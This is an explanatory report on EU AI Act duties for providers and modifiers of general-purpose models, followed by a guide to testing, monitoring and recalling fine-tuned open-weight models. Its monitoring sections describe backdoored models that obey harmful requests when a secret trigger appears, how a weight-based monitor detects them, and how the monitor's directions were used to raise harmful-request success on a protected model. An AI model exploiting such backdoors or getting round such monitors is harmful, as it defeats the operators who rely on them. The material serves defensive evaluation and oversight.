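The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, argues that the requests show the office expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or carry systemic risk, written their documentation and appointed a representative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI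 Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, the requests went to more than 30 providers, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency.

A request for information is not a finding that a provider has broken the law. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office plans to keep relying on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

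A company that fine-tunes a model below the threshold isn't a provider of the model, so it is unlikely to receive one of these letters. It may still benefit from them, because a developer that knows the AI Office may ask for its files has more reason to prepare them. The office has also opened a channel where companies that build on a model can report its developer, for example for failing to supply documentation.

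Companies above the threshold may need to keep their own files for a long time. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules from October under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, to a maximum of ten years. An adapted model could have gone through several versions by then, and the staff who trained it may have left.

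National authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The bank in the table may therefore face a regulator with little experience of adapted models when its duties begin.

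### Comparison with California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, uses an absolute threshold. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including both the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. They must publish information about a new model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, when they release it.

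Under California's law, the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. A company that downloads a frontier model and trains an adapter for it therefore has no duties under the law. California's rule is clearer than the EU's because nobody needs to know how much computing power someone else used, but it addresses downstream modifiers even less. The EU at least has a general test of significant change, which the Commission could apply more strictly in future.

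### Change control for medical devices

Medical regulators have long dealt with products that change after approval. In the United States, the manufacturer of a device that reached the market by the usual clearance route needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Getting a new clearance each time would be impractical for software that its manufacturer retrains every few months, so since December 2022 the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

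The FDA recommends that such a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Suppose the plan is to retrain a model each year on recent scans and release it only if it misses no more tumours than the current version. The manufacturer can release a retrained model that passes this test, but a model that also reads a new type of scan falls outside the plan.

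The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider set it out in advance and the original assessment covered it. Under both provisions, the need for approval depends on whether someone assessed the change beforehand, so a small update can require approval even when a large one does not.

Approving each update still doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery. Its score influences a second system that suggests doses of anaesthetic and a third that decides when to raise an alarm about a patient. The first system's vendor retrains it on data from more recent patients, following the approved plan. Its scores become more accurate for elderly patients, but the other two systems were validated with the old scores and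 may now work less well, even though nobody has changed them.

Change control also depends on a manufacturer that controls the product. If a hospital trained its own adapter for a vendor's model, the vendor's plan wouldn't cover it. Most open-weight models have no approved purpose or original assessment either, so there is nothing to compare a later version with. An organisation that adapts one could use the same method by writing down, before it retrains the model, which changes it will allow and which test results would stop the release.

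### Proposals for reform

The simplest reform would be to keep the current threshold and publish better voluntary guidance. Endal and colleagues describe a cautious approach in which a company documents every modification, even when it may not have to. They argue that this is manageable because companies need most of the same records for other reasons. Guidance is also easy to update as methods change. However, voluntary documentation on public model sites is poor, and the companies that most need to improve are the least likely to follow guidance.

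Another option is to give every modifier direct duties. Endal and colleagues cite work by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who count fine-tuning, distillation, changes to a model's architecture and tampering with its parameters to remove safeguards as substantial modifications. The argument for direct duties is that modifiers choose the training data and know how they will use the model, while the original developer usually knows neither. But Hugging Face hosts tens of thousands of adapters, many of them by individuals, and a regulator could not check them all. The same duties would also apply to a student's experiment and a bank's customer service model. Exempting people who don't offer their model to the public or use it in a business would remove much of that burden, but the duties would then not cover free adapters that companies later download.

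Original developers could instead be required to consider likely variants of their models before release, as Tse and colleagues recommend. A developer could fine-tune its model on common kinds of data, such as medical conversations or code, and publish how its safety changes. These tests would help thousands of modifiers, most of whom have less money and expertise than the developer.

A developer can't test every dataset, and the same kind of data has different effects even on models in one family. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. Full liability for every variant would probably lead some developers to stop publishing weights. A duty to test foreseeable modifications is easier to defend than liability for all of them.

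A combined test would keep the computing threshold and add a second trigger based on consequences. This would address the main objection to the present rule, that small updates can have large effects. But if the trigger were a measured loss of safety, a company would have to test its model to find out whether it was required to test it. The result could also depend on the benchmark, judge or random seed, and a company could choose a combination that kept the measured loss below the limit.

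Regulators could avoid this by using facts that a company knows before training, such as who will use the model, what decisions it will influence and whether the training is meant to remove refusals. Article 25 already works similarly for high-risk uses. This approach would still miss a general chatbot that loses its refusals by accident, because its purpose looks harmless and its training takes little computing power. To cover that case, the second trigger would have to include any adapted model that a business offers to the public. The business would have to do no more than test the model before and after the change and keep the results.

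## Testing an adapted model before release and monitoring it in use

A careless comparison of a model before and after a change can miss a real loss of safety or show one that never happened. The tester has to ask both versions the same questions under the same settings, include enough questions, and test the exact file that customers will use.

### The order of a release test

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for companies that deploy open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents the guidance as a shared taxonomy of risks with evaluations and controls. According to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026), the two companies urge organisations to verify a model's origin before testing it and to add their own safety controls. Verifying the origin first makes sense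 because results from testing the wrong file don't apply to the model an organisation intends to deploy.

A release test could then go as follows:

1. Check the hashes of the base, adapter and configuration files, and check that the adapter's declared base is the one on the server.
2. Write down which results would stop the release.
3. Run the base model and the adapted model on the same tests.
4. Convert the adapted model to the form that will ship, and run the tests again.
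5. Have people read the answers on which the automatic judges disagree.
6. Give all the results to the person who approves the release.

Studies of adapted models support comparing them with their base and testing the converted file. The advice to set limits in advance and have people read the disputed answers is based on judgement. A team that sets its limits after seeing the results can easily choose ones the model already meets.

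The table shows six kinds of test, using the clinic's letter-writing model as the example.

| Test | Material | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Doctors' notes to turn into letters | An adapter that does nothing, or works badly after conversion |
| General ability | Ordinary text and a few public benchmarks | Damage outside the task |
| Coherence | Harmless open-ended questions, each asked many times | Stock replies, nonsense, emergent misalignment |
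| Refusal | Harmful requests from at least two benchmarks | Weakened safety training |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound alarming | Needless refusals |
| Domain | Notes with a missing dose, requests to alter a patient's record | Failures specific to medicine |

Testing only the adapter's own task can be badly misleading. When Xie and Alanwar increased the strength of their adapters, the models first got worse at predicting ordinary text, and got worse at the adapter's task only at much higher strengths. A clinic that checked only its letters would therefore notice this kind of damage late.

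Testers should check that a model's answers are coherent before measuring refusals, because an automatic judge can label a meaningless answer unsafe. To test general ability, Seth and colleagues run every model on the same set of benchmarks so that different adapters can be compared, and add one benchmark matched to the training data.

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) shows why refusals and over-refusals should be measured together. The company, which sells safety training for models, gave NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning further training of this kind and tested it on 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that looked similar. The model's risk score fell from 25.8 to 15.3, but its over-refusal score rose from 8.0% to 12.5%, a change that the risk score alone would not have revealed.

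For a domain test, Scale AI wrote 260 requests to profile people, for example by guessing which job candidates were foreign-born, and paired each with a lawful version of the same task that involved no profiling. Another NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, declined only 8% of the profiling requests before further training. Scale AI also changed a name, stated trait or school in an otherwise identical file and checked whether the model's decision changed. A bank could run this second test on its loan model. If the model answers only "approve" or "decline", a program can compare the two decisions without a judge.

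### Testing the exact form that will ship

The same weights can behave differently under different settings. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Scale AI tested it with this "thinking" on and off. Before safety training, its risk score was 25.8 with thinking on and 56.4 with it off. In another test, after safety training, the model pointed out a missing fact 86% of the time with thinking on but only 37% with it off. If the clinic tested the model with thinking on and later switched it off to save money, the file's hash would stay the same, but the model would be much more likely to overlook a missing dose.

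Temperature also affects test results, and Fraser and colleagues note that safety benchmarks have used values from 0.01 to 1.0. The clinic should test both the base model and the adapted one with the temperature, system prompt and chat template that its doctors will use.

Sandha and colleagues found that merging and quantisation can remove much of a small update. Strong compression may also weaken safety. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments by Kumar and others in which 2-bit models were more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit ones. If the clinic has time for only one comparison, it should compare the base model with the released file. Testing the adapter at run time mainly helps to identify which step caused a problem.

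### How many prompts a refusal test needs

Suppose the true refusal rate on harmful requests is 87% for the base model and 82% for the adapted model. A test with a finite number of prompts might miss this drop by chance. Tests are usually designed to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two rates are equal.

If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number needed per model is

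n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.87 and p₂ = 0.82, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.1131 + 0.1476) / 0.0025 ≈ 818

or about 820 prompts per model. The difference between the rates is squared, so detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many.

If each model is given 200 prompts, the expected result is 174 refusals against 164, a gap of five percentage points. Two equally safe models would differ by more than about seven points by chance in one comparison out of 20, so the clinic could not conclude from a five-point gap that the models differ in safety. The test would detect a real five-point fall only about 28% of the time.

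The refusal rates that Seth and colleagues report for their clinical assistant are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests they used 200 prompts per benchmark. That was plenty to establish a fall from 87.0% to 57.5%, but 200 prompts would usually be too few to establish a fall to 82%.

A result of "no significant difference" is also weak evidence that a model is safe. If both models refused exactly 87% of 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −6.6 to +6.6 points. With 820 prompts, it would run from −3.3 to +3.3. The clinic should therefore decide on the largest fall in refusal rate it would accept and check that the whole interval stays within that limit.

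### Why pairing the prompts can help

Some harmful requests are easy to refuse and others are cleverly disguised. Giving the original and adapted models the same prompts ensures that neither gets a harder test. The tester can then count only the prompts on which the two models behaved differently.

Suppose the base model refuses 174 of 200 prompts and the adapted model refuses 164 of the same prompts, with 14 refused only by the base model and four only by the adapted model. If training had made no difference, each of these 18 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. If the totals are instead treated as two separate samples, the probability of a difference at least this large is about 17%. Comparing the models prompt by prompt therefore gives fairly good evidence of a change that the totals alone don't establish,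 without requiring more prompts.

In this example the models disagree on 9% of prompts, so about 280 shared prompts give 80% power. If they disagreed on 15%, the test would need about 470. If they agreed no more often than chance, pairing would not reduce the number of prompts, and the clinic would again need about 820. A tester can estimate the disagreement rate from a small pilot. Pairing should help most when the adapter changes the model only a little.

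### Repeated answers and imperfect judges

Asking each question several times shows how much the model's behaviour varies, but five answers to one prompt contain less information than one answer to each of five prompts. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.7, then 1,000 answers from 200 prompts are worth

1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.7) ≈ 263

independent ones. Repetition is most useful for rare failures, such as a model that explains how to forge a prescription one time in ten.

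Errors by the judge also increase the sample size needed. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of refusals and 10% of other answers. True refusal rates of 87% and 82% would then appear as 79.6% and 75.6%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, and the number of separate prompts needed for 80% power rises from about 820 to about 1,700 per model. Errors of this size are realistic, since the judge that Fraser and colleagues used had an agreement score of 0.81 with human labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

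The clinic could use a second judge to find labels that need checking, accepting the label when the judges agree and having a person decide the rest. It should also check a random sample of the agreed labels, because a second judge won't correct mistakes that both make.

More tests also mean more false alarms. Ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The clinic could choose two measures in advance as decisive, such as serious errors in letters and refusals of harmful requests, and use the others to identify what needs a closer look.

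A large test measures how one file behaves, but not how much behaviour varies between files trained with the same recipe. The Llama models that Fraser and colleagues trained with different seeds differed by nine percentage points, and asking any one of them 10,000 questions wouldn't have revealed that difference. If the clinic retrains each month with the same settings, each new file needs its own test.

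### Counting intruder dimensions

Weight checks can reveal changes that the clinic's questions miss. The simplest is to count intruder dimensions, the strong new directions associated with forgetting. This needs no prompts or judge, and the results are stable. When Xie and Alanwar retrained two rank-256 adapters with two further seeds each, the strength at which intruders appeared typically varied by about 20%, which was the gap between the strengths they measured.

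A high intruder count is a good reason to extend the general-ability tests, but the count is much less useful for judging safety. Xie and Alanwar compared intruders with how well models predict ordinary text, not with refusals, so their results don't show how often the count would miss a safety problem or raise a false alarm. The refusal test is still needed when the count is zero, because fully fine-tuned models rarely have intruders and can still stop refusing harmful requests.

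### Monitoring the directions that training changed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turn the weight update into a monitor that runs while people use the model. It needs the base and adapted weights but none of the training data:

1. Subtract the base weights from the adapted weights for two matrices in each layer, the attention output and the final matrix of the feed-forward block.
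2. Take the 20 strongest output directions of each difference. A model with 32 layers gives 1,280 directions.
3. Run ordinary requests through the model, and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
4. Flag any later request in which a token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

A hidden trigger should activate a trained direction much more strongly than normal traffic does. An ordinary request causes a false alarm when it sets a new high or low on any direction, which should happen less often with use. After n ordinary requests, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a new high on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low, so with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 requests, but the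 measured rates were already lower than that.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that other people or they themselves had trained to obey harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appeared.

| How the backdoor got in | Triggered requests flagged | False alarms on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, a fifth kind | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
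| Reinforcement learning, one kind | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The 66.7% detection rate is below the range of 93% to 100% given in the paper's summary. The paper suggests that the monitor missed more in this case because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary traffic. Detection was much better in a repeat test with different words. An attacker could presumably choose common words on purpose.

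These percentages count a request as flagged if the monitor raised an alarm at any point before the answer ended. For the fifth LoRA trigger, the monitor flagged only 27.3% of requests before the model began to write. An operator who wants to block harmful answers would have to hold each answer back until the check finished.

The method also has practical weaknesses. It widens the range after every alarm, so a second use of the same trigger might pass. An operator should stop it from learning from a flagged request until someone has read the request. If an adapter modifies only other matrices, such as the attention queries and values, the monitor has no difference to analyse. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the adapted weights without the base, detection ranged from perfect to almost random, which is another reason to keep the exact base file.

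They also tested models that developers had trained to suppress certain knowledge. The monitor flagged between 36.2% and 95.4% of requests about the suppressed topics, so good results on backdoors don't carry over to every kind of change. An attacker can also use the directions. The team raised the success rate of harmful requests to one protected model from 9.6% to 82.1% by removing the directions from its activations and adding a short prefix to the prompts.

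### Comparing activations before and after tuning

Another check is to run the same request through the base and adapted models and measure how much their activations differ. Comparing activations on known harmful and harmless prompts can help explain a behavioural result, as it did for the medical model Chhabra and colleagues studied.

The size of the activation difference was an unreliable alarm for unknown triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on five models with backdoors, allowing 2% false alarms, and it detected 97.4%, 96.5%, 51.8%, 19.8% and 11.5% of triggered requests. Their weight-based monitor detected at least 98.7% in every model. BEAT, which doesn't use the weights or activations, detected between 0.3% and 32.0%. The monitor's developers ran this comparison, so someone else should repeat it.

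Comparing activations on live traffic would also require running both models on every request, roughly doubling the computation. The weight-based monitor uses the base model only once, during set-up.

A release decision should still depend on what the model writes. The weight-based monitor is most useful after release, because users will send requests that no tester thought of. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, someone would have to read about 50 false alarms a day at a service with 10,000 requests a day, and about one every two days at a clinic with 100 letters a day.

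### Logging what produced each answer

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own servers takes on work that a hosted provider would otherwise do. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, lists controlling access, monitoring usage, safeguarding against inappropriate content and managing vulnerabilities as part of this work.

For each answer, the log should record the time, the hashes of the base file and every active adapter, the scale of each adapter, and the versions of the configuration and system prompt. It should also include the temperature, whether thinking was on, and the result of any safety gate or monitor. A release number can stand for settings that never change. The server should log what it actually loaded, because a request for adapter A at scale 1 does not prove that the server used that adapter at that scale.

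The operator can catch some mistakes by running a few fixed prompts each time the server starts and comparing the token probabilities with those from the approved release. A large difference suggests that the server loaded the wrong file or applied the wrong scale. This checks only that the server is running the approved model, so it doesn't measure the model's quality.

The clinic's prompts contain medical information, so keeping a log of full conversations is a risk. The clinic could keep the technical entries for years and delete the conversation text much sooner, except where an incident is under investigation. Which fields to log and how long to keep them are matters of judgement. NVIDIA recommends reviewing runtime logs before production, and lists "behavior drift after customization" among the things a model audit should test.

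The provider of a hosted service could change the model without changing its version name, so customers have more reason to rerun a fixed set of tests every month.

### Reviewing answers and reporting incidents

Reviewers should read a random sample of answers as well as those that users or monitors flag. They can estimate how often the model fails only from the random sample. If 1% of answers contain a serious error, reading 50 gives about a 40% chance of seeing at least one, and reading 300 gives about a 95% chance. If reviewers find no serious errors in 300 answers, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%.

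The clinic's doctors already check every draft letter, so the clinic can collect their corrections with little extra work. It shouldn't rely on the corrections alone, because a busy doctor may stop reading carefully after a few hundred good letters.

When someone reports a harmful answer, the clinic should save the conversation and its log entry, then run the same prompt repeatedly on the released file and the base model. If only the released file fails, the adapter or the conversion is the likely cause. If the base model fails too, other organisations using it may have the same problem, and the clinic should tell its developer. It helps to decide beforehand who may switch the model off and which reports are serious enough to justify doing so before the cause is known.

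### Changes that require new tests

A calendar date is a poor trigger for retesting a model whose files and use haven't changed. These events are better ones:

| Event | Reason to test again | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the base | An adapter can load on the wrong version without an error | All tests, preferably after retraining |
| New training data | Similar-looking data can affect refusals differently | All tests |
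| Changed adapter scale | Doubling the scale broke one model and barely affected another | General ability, then refusals |
| New combination of adapters | Adapters that work separately can fail together | All tests on that exact combination |
| New number format or serving software | Rounding can remove part of the update | Task, refusals and coherence |
| New system prompt, users or purpose | The earlier tests may not cover the new requests | Domain and refusals |

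Experiments support the first five entries. The last is based partly on evidence that the system prompt can reveal or hide a trait, and partly on judgement about changes of use. How much of the suite to repeat is also a judgement.

Testing every combination of adapters quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten adapters can form 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty sets. At 820 prompts for each set, the refusal test alone would need about 839,000 answers. If each adapter can be off or set to any of three strengths, there are over a million combinations.

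Testing all 45 pairs of ten adapters would not establish that any three are safe together. A simpler rule is to let the server load only combinations that someone has tested at exactly the same scales. An organisation with ten adapters then has ten models to test if it allows one adapter at a time, and 55 if it also allows pairs. A team that wants a third adapter active can request that combination, and the organisation can judge whether the benefit justifies another test.

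### Rollback and recall

To roll back, the operator restores the previous approved release, including its adapter, configuration, system prompt and gate. Restoring only the weights could create an untested combination. If the adapter was merged, the operator needs to have kept the whole earlier file.

Switching the adapter off quickly stops its effects, but the base model may not be a safe substitute. In the clinic's tests, the base model made serious errors in far more letters than the released file did. Until a better version is ready, the clinic might do better to have doctors write the letters. It should practise a rollback before release so that it doesn't discover during an emergency that the old configuration is missing.

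A faulty base model is harder to deal with because many other models can depend on it. Nobody can recall open weights, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), so each organisation has to withdraw its own copies. Each organisation should therefore follow the developer's security notices and record where it sent any model it built from the base.

When an organisation receives a warning that a model version is faulty, it can use its records to find everything built on that version, including any data the model generated. It can then stop the affected releases, starting with those that could do the most harm, and notify customers who received copies.

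Attaching the old adapter to the corrected base is only a temporary test, because the adapter was trained on different weights. Training a new adapter on the corrected base is safer if the training data is sound. Training the faulty version further is unlikely to be a good repair for a backdoor, since LoRA tends to preserve harmful behaviour planted earlier. These recall steps are judgements based on how adapted models inherit weights and data, so an organisation should rehearse them with a simulated fault.

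### What a small organisation can afford

The automatic tests take little computation. Suppose the clinic asks both models 820 questions and collects five answers to each, averaging 300 tokens, for a total of 2.46 million tokens. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Training the adapter on 7,200 letters of 500 tokens, with three passes through the data, takes up to 5 × 10¹⁷. The test therefore needs less than a tenth of the computation required for full fine-tuning on the same letters, although generating text uses a GPU less efficiently than training does.

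Scale AI's training against profiling took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186, or roughly $7 per GPU-hour. At that rate, ten GPU-hours of testing would cost about $70. Expert time costs far more. If a doctor needs three minutes to check a letter, checking 400 letters takes 20 hours.

| Step | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Check hashes and the declared base | Minutes | Recorded cases of mismatched adapters |
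| Run automatic tests on the base and the released file | A few GPU-hours | Many studies of adapted models |
| Have experts read domain answers | About 20 hours for 400 letters | Case studies; the number of letters is a judgement |
| Log releases and keep the last approved version | Storage and some engineering | Judgement |
| Allow only tested combinations | Less flexibility | Experiments show the risk; the limit is a judgement |
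| Monitor weight directions | Set-up and time to read alarms | Mainly one study |

Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote their guidance for enterprises, but a small clinic with fewer staff can still use the taxonomy to decide which risks apply to it. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench, a companion set of open tests that NVIDIA and its partners offer for measuring those risks. A clinic checking a letter-writing tool for doctors has little need for the tests about planted instructions that waste tokens, but it badly needs a test for missing facts. Scale AI found that some of the risks had no public test, so the clinic will have to write part of its domain test itself.

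Small organisations can also save money by simplifying the system. Using one adapter at one fixed scale, without merging, leaves fewer forms of the model to test and makes rollback easier. The clinic could leave out the weight monitor at first, since its doctors read every draft and outsiders can't send requests. A public chatbot has neither protection, so an organisation that can't afford to test one properly should use the model only for internal drafts.
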